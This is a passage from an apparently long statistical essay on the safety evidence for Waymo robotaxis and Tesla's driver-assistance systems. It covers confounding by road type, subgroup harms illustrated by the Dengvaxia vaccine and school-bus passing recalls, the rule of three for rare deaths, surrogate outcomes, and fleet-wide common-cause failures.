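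The 10% figure depends heavily on the ratio of 2.01. A ratio of 1.5 would make Autopilot 26% better, and a ratio of 3 would make it 19% worse. A ratio near 3 is plausible. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, points out that in a newer Tesla report the baseline for American drivers has 2.97 times as many major collisions per mile off highways as on them, although that report may define both highways and collisions differently. Tesla has also since revised its old crash rates, as Goodall described in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023). Even so, the published 43% difference was mostly, and possibly entirely, due to the types of road driven.

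Tesla now does some of this splitting itself. Its *Article 39*, a set of studies supporting its application for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), gives results by class of road. Compared with Teslas driven manually with active safety features, cars using the system had 69% fewer major collisions per mile on arterial roads, 50% fewer on the smaller streets known as urban collectors, and 40% fewer on local streets. The reduction therefore remains after the split that removed most of the earlier one. It was smallest on local streets, where the system had also driven the fewest miles.

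Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, any of which might influence when drivers switch the system on. Koopman calls this the problem of easy miles. He mentions reports that the system turns itself off in sun glare, in which case those dangerous minutes would be counted as manual driving. Tesla describes a comparison within its own fleet as the most direct one available. That comparison addresses the objection that new cars are safer than old ones, but not drivers' choices about when to use the system.

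Easy miles could fully explain the 40% reduction on local streets if hard conditions there were at least 1.7 times as dangerous as easy ones and drivers sorted the two almost perfectly. The 69% reduction on arterial roads is harder to explain this way, because hard conditions would have to be at least 3.2 times as dangerous.

### Waymo's cities and crash types

All five cities on Waymo's safety hub show fewer injury crashes, with reductions from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. The only published city result that shows the opposite is the IIHS figure for Austin, which is based on two crashes.

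The mix of cities couldn't have produced a reversal on the hub. Weighting the five human benchmarks by Waymo's own miles in each city gives 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, exactly the overall benchmark that Waymo uses. Waymo's crash rate and the human benchmark therefore reflect the same mix of cities, so the overall reduction has to fall between the smallest and largest city reductions. Where it falls depends on the weights. San Francisco has the largest reduction and the benchmark most open to dispute, and leaving it out lowers the overall reduction from 82% to 73%.

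The results vary more by type of crash. The table shows injury crashes through June 2026 alongside the number expected for human drivers over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Expected | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 201 | 24 | 88% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
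| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Following from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| All others | about 55 | about 19 | about 65% |
| Total | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

The "all others" row includes head-on and backing crashes, which Waymo leaves out of its published table for injuries. Subtraction suggests about 16 of these crashes, against 35 expected. Among crashes in which an airbag went off, Waymo had fewer than expected of every type it lists, but the differences for head-on crashes (9 against 13) and crashes that followed from an earlier one (19 against 30) were small enough to be due to chance.

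The table splits crashes by type rather than by the conditions a car drives in, such as the road or city, so every row covers the same 271.3 million miles. The total is therefore the sum of the rows. If Waymo has fewer crashes in every row, it must have fewer in total, and Simpson's paradox can't arise.

The headline still depends on how common each type of crash is among human drivers. The overall reduction is the average of the reductions for each type, weighted by its share of the human benchmark. Front-to-rear crashes are 16.5% of the benchmark, and the reduction for all other types together is 89%:

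0.165 × 48% + 0.835 × 89% = 82%

Now suppose that Waymo moved to a place where front-to-rear crashes were 60% of the benchmark, and that its cars did as well against each type as they do now:

0.60 × 48% + 0.40 × 89% = 64%

The cars would be driving exactly as before, but the headline would have dropped by 18 points.

Freeways would probably shift the mix in that direction, since they have no ordinary intersections and few people on foot. Removing intersection, pedestrian and cyclist crashes from the table leaves 152 Waymo crashes against 462 expected, a reduction of 67%. This is only a rough guide, because the cars may be better or worse at avoiding each type of crash at higher speeds. A proper comparison will need human crash rates for freeways alone. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, have published such rates for urban areas in Arizona, California, Georgia and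 Texas, but Waymo doesn't yet have enough freeway miles for the comparison.

### Hitting and being hit

The 48% is also an average, since it combines front-to-rear crashes in which the car hits another vehicle with those in which it gets hit. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared federal reports of driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human crashes. Human drivers hit another vehicle from behind about as often as they are hit from behind. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle only 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, with an interval of 5 to 23.

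If that ratio also holds for Waymo's 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, its cars hit the vehicle ahead about 9 times and were hit from behind about 79 times. Human drivers would have had about 85 of each. Waymo's cars would therefore have hit the vehicle ahead about 89% less often, but been hit from behind only about 7% less often. The estimate is rough, since Jang's ratio comes from several companies and an earlier period, but it suggests that nearly all of the improvement is in crashes where the Waymo car hits the vehicle ahead, which is the part the car controls.

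Jang checked whether driverless cars cause others to hit them by braking abruptly, and found no signs of unusual stopping in rear-end crashes. The driverless cars were already stationary at impact in 52% of these crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. These figures don't rule out hard braking by cars that were still moving. But if hard braking were a large problem, other drivers would probably hit Waymo's cars more often than they hit each other, and on this estimate they hit them slightly less often.

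### Splits that nobody has published

Waymo doesn't publish its results by weather or time of day, and either could make its mix of driving conditions easier or harder than the benchmark's. Neither is likely to account for the whole result. For the mix alone to produce an 82% reduction in injury crashes, the worst conditions would have to be at least 5.6 times as dangerous per mile as the best, and Waymo would have to drive almost entirely in the best while people drove almost entirely in the worst. For the 95% reduction in serious crashes, the ratio would have to be about 19. A less extreme difference in mix could still change either figure by several percentage points.

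These limits apply only to conditions already in the record. Reweighting needs a crash rate for each condition, and Waymo's cars don't yet have one for snow.

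## Who may be harmed behind a good average

An average can be right about the total while some of the people behind it are worse off. Suppose everyone in a city starts with the same risk of injury, and a new system halves that risk for 95% of them and doubles it for the other 5%. The average risk is then

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.575

of what it was before, a fall of 42.5%. Unlike the totals in Simpson's paradox, this one needs no reweighting, because the system really does prevent injuries. But one person in twenty now faces twice the danger. This is a subgroup harm, a higher risk for some people or in some situations that a favorable average conceals. With these numbers, the average would still show an improvement until a third of the city was worse off.

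The average does limit how badly any one group can be doing:

group's rate relative to its benchmark ≤ overall rate relative to the benchmark ÷ group's share of the benchmark harm

Waymo's cars have 18% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, so any group that accounts for more than 18% of the expected crashes must be better off. A group that accounts for 1% of them could have at most 18 times as many crashes as expected. That extreme is very unlikely, since every injury crash on Waymo's record would have to involve that group. But a threefold increase for the group would lower the overall 82% reduction by less than three percentage points, too little for anyone to notice from that figure alone.

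### A vaccine that harmed a minority

The clearest real case is Dengvaxia, Sanofi Pasteur's vaccine against dengue and the first to be licensed. Dengue is a mosquito-borne virus with four types, and a second infection, with a different type from the first, is more likely to be severe. In two large trials, covering children aged 2 to 16 in ten countries, Dengvaxia prevented about 57% and 61% of dengue cases. Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues (2019) report in *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees in the Philippines* that among children aged 9 and over, the vaccine reduced severe dengue by 93% and hospital admissions for dengue by 81% in the 25 months after the first dose.

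The one warning sign was that, among children aged 2 to 5, the vaccinated were hospitalized with dengue more often than the unvaccinated. Either the vaccine was risky for young children because of their age, or it was risky for children who had never had dengue, who are more common in that age group. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had taken blood before vaccination from only some of the children. Regulators licensed the vaccine for ages 9 and up, where the trials showed no such increase.

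The Philippines began vaccinating 9- and 10-year-olds in badly affected regions in 2016. In November 2017 Sanofi announced the results of a new analysis. The company had used a blood test that could mostly distinguish past infection from vaccination to work out from later samples who had been infected before the trial. By the time of the announcement, more than 830,000 Filipino children had received at least one dose. The country suspended the program.

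*Effect of Dengue Serostatus on Dengue Vaccine Safety and Efficacy* (2018) reports that over five years, 3.06% of vaccinated children who had never had dengue before went to hospital with it, compared with 1.87% of similar unvaccinated children. Among children who had already had dengue, the figures were 0.75% with the vaccine and 2.47% without. According to *Dengue Vaccine* (2021), the recommendations of the US government's vaccine advisers, the vaccine probably acts like a silent first infection, so a child's first real infection behaves like a second one.

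Flasche and colleagues assumed that 85% of the vaccinated Filipino children had already had dengue, which leaves about 125,000 who hadn't. The table shows the hospital admissions for dengue expected over five years among 100,000 children with the same mix, based on the trial rates for children aged 9 to 16.

| | Had dengue before (85,000) | Never had dengue (15,000) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the vaccine | 1,598 | 164 | 1,762 |
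| With the vaccine | 323 | 236 | 559 |
| Difference | 1,275 fewer | 72 more | 1,203 fewer |

The vaccine reduces hospital admissions by 68% overall but increases them by 44% among children who had never had dengue. It prevents about 18 admissions for each one it causes, the same ratio Flasche and colleagues found. For severe dengue, their ratio was about 10 to 1. The vaccine would have reduced total admissions even where only a quarter of children had already had dengue.

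The early figures also ended around the time the extra risk became visible, about two years after the first dose. The 93% figure covered 25 months.

Nobody could say afterwards which children the dengue vaccine had harmed. Flasche and colleagues estimated that it would cause 28% of the severe cases among vaccinated children. About half of the severe cases would occur in children who had already had dengue and whom the vaccine had failed to protect, and the rest would have happened without the vaccine. The Philippine public and media widely blamed the vaccine for all the severe cases, and trust in other vaccines also fell.

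The World Health Organization (WHO) changed its advice to recommend testing children first and vaccinating only those who had already had dengue. According to *Correlation between reported dengue illness history and seropositivity in rural Thailand*, countries could still consider vaccinating without testing in areas where testing wasn't feasible and at least 80% of children aged 9 and over had been infected.

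### Groups without a label

An analyst can check a group for harm only if the data show who belongs to it. The Dengvaxia trials were missing data on which participants had already been infected with dengue, and splitting the results by sex or country would not have revealed this.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, writing about medical imaging in 2020, called this problem hidden stratification. One of their examples was software for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Many of the patients in the images already had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The software did much worse on patients without a drain, who are the ones who still need a diagnosis.

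Suppose that 100 patients have a collapsed lung and 80 of them already have a drain. If the software finds 76 of those 80 but only 10 of the other 20, it finds 86% overall. A hospital that relied on it for new cases, which don't yet have drains, would miss half of them. Checking results by age, sex and ethnicity might not reveal this, because patients with and without drains could be spread evenly across those groups. Someone would have to look at the images and think about what the software might be using as a clue.

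### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software update dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. This change meant that a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus might classify itself as being in the way and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

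The first federal investigation began after a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front and down the other side. NHTSA notes that the car passed close to students who were getting off. The Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo vehicles, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that a student was crossing the street during one of them. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations.

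Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. The company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17 and filed a recall on December 10. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes another incident, in Austin on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A fix for the August fault would not have prevented this, because the worker made the immediate mistake.

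On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025. It has kept the total confidential. Waymo says it has greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has had no citations since March. Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened during the winter. NHTSA can open a query without having found that the fix failed.

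None of this affects the 95% figure, which covers only collisions. The absence of collisions is weak evidence that illegal passing is safe. Even at the appalling rate of one child hit per 100 illegal passes, there would be a 78% chance of no collisions in the 25 passes that the two school systems documented.

A child crossing near a stopped bus is hurt only if a car passes, the child is in its path, and the car fails to avoid the child. Stopping prevents the first of these. If the car drives past, the child's safety depends on the car's sensors and brakes, and a child stepping out from in front of the bus may be visible only at the last moment. Waymo points out that its collision-avoidance system was working throughout, but acknowledges in the recall report that driving past a stopped bus may carry more risk than staying stopped.

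It is unknown whether Waymo's cars endanger children at bus stops more than human drivers do. In the January incident, five human drivers passed the same bus. A fair comparison would need the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus, for Waymo and for people, and neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published one. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the recall report doesn't give the figures. There is good evidence that the August release made Waymo's cars worse at stopping for school buses than they had been.

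In a separate case on January 23, 2026, a Waymo struck and injured a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Waymo reported that the child's injuries were minor. No school bus was involved, so this collision doesn't show that the illegal passes were dangerous.

### Real subgroups and false ones

People who look through enough groups will usually find one that seems harmed, even if the system helps everyone equally. Suppose an AI system prevents 20% of injuries, and an analyst splits its users by star sign. Each of the 12 groups would have had 20 injuries without the system, and the expected number with it is 16. Any one group has about a 13% probability of recording more than 20 by chance, so the probability that at least one star sign will appear harmed is about 82%.

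If a system's safety results were divided by star sign and looked bad for Libras, nobody would withdraw the system. But if the 12 groups were neighborhoods or age bands, someone could easily think of an explanation for the same chance result and mistake it for a real effect. The small increase that IIHS found in Austin, based on two crashes, could easily be due to chance.

The best protection is to name the groups before looking at the results, and to choose them based on how the system might harm them. Doctors already knew that second dengue infections were more dangerous than first ones, so past infection was an obvious way to group participants in the vaccine trials. For robotaxis, a reviewer might list people whom the sensors could have trouble recognizing and situations where two driving rules conflict, such as when a car must stop for a school bus but also keep out of its way.

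Next, the analyst has to check whether the record could reveal the harm if it existed. If the benchmark predicts 10 crashes for a group and the system has doubled the group's risk, a standard test with a false alarm rate of at most 5% would detect the doubling about 84% of the time. If the benchmark predicts only two crashes, the test would detect the doubling only about 21% of the time, so a reassuring result would be very weak evidence that the risk hadn't doubled.

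Waymo's record is long enough to detect harm to some groups but not others. Human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, so a group involved in 1% of them would have had about 10, just enough to detect a doubling. At human drivers' rates, the same group would have had only 0.6 serious crashes. Waymo would need to drive about 4.7 billion miles, 17 times its present record, before that number reached 10. When a company reports that it found no harm to a small group, the first thing to ask is how many cases of harm would have been expected in that group.

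The Dengvaxia trials had thousands of participants, and adding more wouldn't have helped. Without a blood sample from every child before vaccination, the researchers could not reliably separate those who had already had dengue from those who hadn't. Taking those samples would have cost money, but very little compared with the harm of discovering the risk to previously uninfected children after 830,000 vaccinations.

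The last step is to correct for the number of comparisons. An analyst who tests 12 groups at the usual 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm even if no group is harmed. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a level of about 0.4% for each group. This lowers the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5% but makes real harms harder to detect.

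The dengue result shows that such a correction can hide a real harm. Among children of all ages who had never had dengue, the vaccine raised the hospitalization rate by 75%, with an interval of 14% to 170%. Chance alone would produce evidence this strong only about 1% of the time, yet the result would not have been significant after a correction for five or more groups. For children aged 9 to 16, the ages for which the vaccine was licensed, the estimate was a 41% increase, with an interval from 26% lower to 168% higher. That estimate doesn't establish harm by itself, so the case for harm at those ages depends on the results in younger children and on the biology.

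The trials give much stronger evidence that the vaccine worked differently in the two groups. It raised the rate by 75% in one and lowered it by 68% in the other, and the intervals are far apart. An analyst should test for such a difference before asking whether a single group is worse off. If the effect is probably the same in everyone, the overall average is usually a better guide to a small group than the group's own few events, but it is a poor guide if the effect in that group clearly differs.

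These precautions apply when someone is searching through data, not when engineers have already traced a fault. Waymo's engineers could see in the software why cars were driving past buses, so nobody needed a significance test to justify a fix.

### Should the total decide?

People disagree about how a confirmed harm to a subgroup should affect the decision to deploy. Some think the total number of deaths should decide it. In their view, refusing a system that prevents more deaths than it causes means accepting extra deaths, and the people who would die are no less important because they belong to a larger group. Koopman and Widen attribute a similar view to Kalra and Groves of RAND, whom they read as arguing that any measurable fall in deaths is a reason to deploy sooner.

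There is a good argument for this position. If the people in the city at the start of this section had to choose before they knew whether they would be among the 95% or the 5%, each would cut their expected risk by 42.5% by accepting the system, so they would all have a reason to agree to it. Many road risks are close to this case, since most people are passengers on some days and pedestrians on others.

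A good average is less convincing when people know in advance which group they are in. Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill their affluent riders but triple the risk to poorer pedestrians. About 7,500 of the roughly 40,000 people killed on American roads in 2022 were pedestrians. If pedestrian deaths tripled and all others disappeared, the total would fall by about 44%. But someone who walks everywhere and can't afford a robotaxi would face three times the risk and get no benefit.

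Koopman and Widen conclude that a system should not move risk onto an identifiable group, especially a vulnerable one, even if total harm falls. They cite a 2020 European Commission report that recommends that no category of road user should face more harm than before. In another paper, Koopman and Widen propose treating safety as a set of constraints a system must meet, so that a very good result on one cannot make up for failing another.

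Much of their case is a prediction that the public will not accept such a system. They are probably right, and a company that ignores the prediction may lose its permission to operate, as the makers of Dengvaxia lost their program in the Philippines. But the public can be wrong to reject something, so the prediction doesn't settle whether deploying the system is morally right.

Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, discusses a patent for a self-driving car that moves sideways within its lane. With a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, it shifts toward the small car, because a collision with the truck would be worse. This lowers the total risk, but over millions of miles truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more. Nobody asked the drivers of small cars, and they get no benefit in exchange.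 Goodall calls this unfair, though he thinks the public might accept it if the company explained openly how its software distributes risk.

A strict ban on raising any group's risk would rule out almost any change, because if the groups are narrow enough, one will always do worse. Koopman's wording allows for this by asking for no "substantive increase" in risk to an identifiable group, but someone still has to decide how large an increase is substantive and how it compares with the gain. Refusing to deploy a system also imposes risk without consent. Koopman and Widen quote an example of Goodall's in which a system kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Rejecting that system would save the 100 pedestrians, but the 1,000 occupants who would die instead didn't consent either.

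WHO's dengue advice falls between judging vaccination only by its total effect and rejecting any increase in harm to any group. The first position would allow unscreened vaccination wherever more than about a quarter of children had already had dengue, or a little over a third if severe cases are the measure. The second would not allow it at any threshold. WHO set the threshold at 80%, where the vaccine prevents about 12 hospital admissions for each one it causes. This gives extra but limited weight to the children the vaccine would harm, which seems a reasonable way to treat a harm that nobody can avoid.

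### Fixing the harm or fencing it off

A regulator often doesn't have to choose between the overall benefit and protecting the minority, because the harm can be avoided. For example, the vaccine can be given only to children who have had dengue, and a chatbot can send users in crisis to a person.

Avoiding a harm means giving up some benefit, and the lost benefit can be larger than the harm. In the table of 100,000 children, vaccinating everyone prevents a net 1,203 admissions. Testing first avoids the 72 that the vaccine causes, but it also denies the vaccine to any previously infected child whom the test misses. Even if the test never wrongly identified a child as previously infected, it would have to recognize at least 94% of previously infected children to prevent as many admissions as vaccinating everyone. A test that recognized 80% would lead to 183 more admissions than no testing.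 Someone who cares only about the total would skip that test, but someone who thinks causing an illness is worse than failing to prevent one might still use it, so the dispute returns, though over fewer cases.

For the school buses, a restriction seems to sacrifice much less of the safety benefit. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when students are usually picked up and dropped off, according to an email from an NHTSA official (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). If those times came to three hours on 180 days a year, they would be about 6% of all hours. The share of trips would be higher because those are busy times. Still, Austin would have kept most of the safety benefit, and other cities would have lost none.

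Waymo declined to pause during school runs. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent software fixes were sufficient. If they had been, a pause would have given up some safe driving without any benefit. But when Waymo made that judgment in early December, the fix had been on all its cars for less than three weeks, and most of the incidents that NHTSA later identified happened after the fix. Pausing during school runs until the cars had shown over a few months that they stayed stopped for school buses would have sacrificed little and protected the children while Waymo found out whether the fix worked.

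## What the record is too short to show

The delay argument is about lives, but deaths are too rare for us to learn much about them from Waymo's crash record. In the United States, about 1.26 people die for every 100 million miles of driving. A fleet no safer than human drivers could easily cover tens of millions of miles without a death, and a single fatal crash could then make it look worse than human drivers. Disasters in which one fault affects thousands of cars at once would be rarer still, and driving more miles is a poor way to find out how likely they are.

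### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and its true death rate is r per mile. If deaths happen independently and at a steady rate, the probability of such a clean record is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. Any higher death rate would make the record less than 5% likely, which gives a 95% upper limit:

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ exposure

This is the rule of three, and it works for any rare event. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without losing a patient can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%, which might still be far too high for that operation.

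A fleet has to drive about 238 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than 1.26 per 100 million miles. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, used a rounder human rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles and got 300 million. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, and he estimated that it would need about 20 years without a death. His mileage calculation is still right, but the 20-year estimate is out of date because the fleet has grown quickly and drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026 alone.

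Each death increases the required distance. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the fleet needs 376 million miles; with two, it becomes 6.3 and the fleet needs 500 million. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of covering 238 million miles without a death, so most fleets that safe would fail the shortest version of the test.

The table shows how far a fleet would have to drive to have at least an 80% chance of demonstrating, at the usual 5% significance level, that its death rate is lower than human drivers'.

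| True reduction in deaths | Deaths expected of human drivers | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 | 238 million |
| 80% | 6.3 | 500 million |
| 50% | 19 | 1.5 billion |
| 20% | 144 | 11 billion |
| 5% | about 2,400 | 190 billion |

This explains the enormous range in an influential 2016 RAND study, which Zipper quotes. The study concluded that driverless cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. The higher figures are for proving a small improvement. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles*, a reply to Slotkin, argues that strong confidence in a lower death rate will take billions of miles. That is right if the cars cut deaths by half or less. If they cut deaths by as much as they seem to cut serious injuries, a few hundred million miles might be enough.

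### Two deaths and three calculations

In January 2026, two journalists drew very different conclusions from the same two fatal crashes. By then, Waymo had published its record up to 127 million miles.

In the first crash, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of cars at a traffic light, one of them a Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of Waymo's filing with the federal regulator, lists the Waymo as stopped. The second crash was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. According to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), an empty Waymo was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the motorcyclist, and its driver fled.

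Zipper cited Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, who divided the 127 million miles by the two fatal crashes. That gives one fatal crash per 64 million miles, which looks worse than the American average of one death per 80 million. Zipper acknowledged that Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash.

Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument that the two figures have different units. Zipper had divided human drivers' miles by deaths, but Waymo's miles by the number of its cars in fatal crashes. Piper calculated that a human-driven vehicle is involved in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, which makes Waymo look slightly better than people. She also criticized a figure of 123 million miles per death for human drivers, which no longer appears in Zipper's corrected article.

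Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash. The Tempe crash involved three vehicles and the San Francisco crash seven, so Waymo's share is 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 deaths.

| Method | Waymo | Human drivers over 127 million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes against deaths | 2 | 1.6 | 25% more |
| Fatal crashes on both sides | 2 | 2.3 | 12% fewer |
| Shares of deaths against deaths | 0.47 | 1.6 | 71% fewer |

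Piper is right about the units, so the second and third rows are legitimate comparisons and the first is not. But all three depend on the same two events, and a count of two has a 95% interval of 0.24 to 7.2. In the second row, that interval ranges from 89% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to more than three times as many. Dividing up the deaths makes the result look more precise without adding any information. If a Waymo had then killed one pedestrian in a crash with no other vehicle, its share would have risen from 0.47 to 1.47, and the 71% reduction would have shrunk to about 8%.

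The record has since more than doubled, to 271.3 million miles through June 2026. It includes three serious crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, which includes Tempe. By Waymo's own rules, the two fatal crashes above should be the Phoenix crash and one of the San Francisco crashes. Unless a police report is missing, the hub's record can therefore include at most one other fatal crash.

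At Piper's rate, human drivers would have had 4.8 fatal crashes over that distance. If Waymo has had two, that is 59% fewer, with an interval from 95% fewer to 49% more. If it has had three, the interval runs from 87% fewer to 81% more. The estimates have improved, but both intervals still include the possibility that the fleet is no safer than human drivers. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports another death, in Dallas on August 7, 2026. That death can't go into this calculation because it happened after June and in a city that the hub doesn't cover.

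Nearly everyone in the dispute, including Piper and Waymo's own director of safety research, agrees that Waymo hasn't driven far enough to settle its death rate. Zipper reports Koopman's estimate that clear comparisons will be possible at around 2 billion miles. At 4 million miles a week, that would take about eight more years, or fewer if the fleet keeps growing. The disagreement is over what to conclude until then. Crashes are much more common than deaths, and there are plenty to compare, so the shortage of miles doesn't support Zipper's conclusion that nobody knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than a trip with a human driver.

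### Whether injuries can stand in for deaths

Piper's more important argument is that the scarcity of deaths hardly matters, because Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes and airbag deployments, so they very probably kill fewer people too. She points out that researchers routinely use a surrogate outcome, a frequent and easily counted event, in place of a very rare one that matters more.

The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from heart medicine. People who have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives by comparing the drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. Patients given encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs, died more than twice as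 often as those given the placebo, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial early. When doctors measured only irregular heartbeats, the drugs had looked as promising as Waymo's record, which Slotkin compares to a trial that ends early because the treatment works.

The drugs did what doctors expected to the heartbeats, but they could also cause fatal heart rhythms of their own. A surrogate is reliable when the treatment affects the final outcome mainly through the surrogate, and when the link between the two stays about the same under treatment. For cars, the link is the share of injury crashes in which someone dies:

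fatal crash rate = injury crash rate × share of injury crashes that are fatal

Waymo's injury crash rate is 18% of the human rate. Its fatal crash rate would equal the human rate only if its injury crashes were 5.6 times as likely to kill someone as those of human drivers.

Some increase in the risk of death per injury crash is plausible. The engineer Henry Liu suggested to Zipper that robotaxi passengers may be less likely to wear seat belts. Waymo requires them to, but some may not comply. The cars also seem to be better at avoiding crashes they would cause than crashes other drivers cause, and a speeding driver who hits a stopped car is especially likely to kill someone. But Piper notes that most people seriously injured on city streets are pedestrians or motorcyclists, so what happens inside the robotaxi matters less than one might think. None of these effects seems likely to raise the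 risk anywhere near 5.6 times.

The number of fatal crashes provides a rough check on whether these reductions extend to deaths. If Waymo's cars had reduced fatal crashes by 82%, the same reduction as for injury crashes, the expected number through June 2026 would be 0.87, and the chance of two or more would be about 22%. For a 95% reduction, the same as for serious crashes, the chance would be only 2.5%. This check uses Piper's national rate, which may not fit the streets where Waymo drives, but it is a reason not to apply the 95% figure to deaths.

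Piper is therefore probably right that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers on the kinds of streets in the record, though the size of the reduction is uncertain. Freeways need separate evidence because a crash at 70 miles per hour is much more likely to be fatal than one at 30.

CAST also suggests looking for ways a driverless fleet could kill people without first having many ordinary injury crashes. There are at least two. A car can block an ambulance without touching anything, and a fault can make many cars dangerous at once.

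### When the software changes

The rule of three assumes a steady rate, but Waymo often changes its software. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" on their incident data after major updates, because a new release could be much more dangerous than the last. Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, replied that the company rigorously tests every major update, including in simulation and on real roads.

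Whether a reset is practical depends on the outcome being measured. Over 4 million miles a week, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes, while Waymo's cars have about 2.7. If a new release drove only as well as people do, Waymo could probably tell within a week. A release that doubled Waymo's own rate would take about a month to detect reliably. But the company would need 60 weeks without a death to show that a release at least matches the human rate for deaths. It would presumably change the software again long before then, so it could not prove a low death rate for any single release.

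A full reset would also discard useful evidence. Most of the software usually stays the same from one release to the next, so the old miles still provide some evidence about the new version, though very little about whatever has changed. The August 2025 release made Waymo's cars worse at stopping for school buses while the company's overall crash figures stayed excellent. A sensible compromise is to keep the old record for the overall rate but require new evidence about any behavior an update could affect.

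### When many cars fail together

The arithmetic also assumes that crashes are independent. This is nearly true of human drivers, since one person falling asleep at the wheel doesn't make others do so. But copies of a driving system can fail together because of a single fault, which is called a common-cause failure. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo's cars had been driving past ramp closures into construction sites. The recall covered almost 4,000 vehicles because they all had the same fault.

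Shared software also has advantages. A fix can reach every car within days, and one car's mistake is evidence about all of them, whereas one human driver's crash would reveal almost nothing about other drivers. The federal investigation of the Santa Monica collision, for example, covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026).

The clearest example of cars failing together is the San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025. When the traffic lights went dark, many Waymos stopped and jammed major intersections. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, suggested that the remote workers who help the cars may have played a role. If hundreds of cars need help at once, a staff large enough for an ordinary day can fall behind, so even cars that could handle a broken traffic light on a normal day could have got stuck that night.

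The blackout, like the delays to San Francisco's emergency crews, barely appears in the crash statistics. The Verge Today (2026) mentions a similar incident in Austin in March 2026, when a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting. A stuck car is mostly a nuisance on an ordinary evening. But an earthquake could knock out the lights and the phone network across a whole city just when ambulances most needed the roads, and many people could die if stuck cars blocked the way.

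Estimates of this risk should be based on how many such emergencies the fleet has been through, not how many miles it has driven. If a fleet had got through ten citywide emergencies without contributing to a death, the probability of a death in the next one could still be as high as 26%. Miles are also the wrong unit for faults that arise inside the fleet. Waymo's record goes back about six years, so the absence of a fleet-wide disaster sets an upper limit of 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5 disasters a year. The limit would be the same if Waymo had driven ten times as far in those six years. Nobody thinks such disasters are that likely, but the record can't show that they are rarer.

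### Heavy tails

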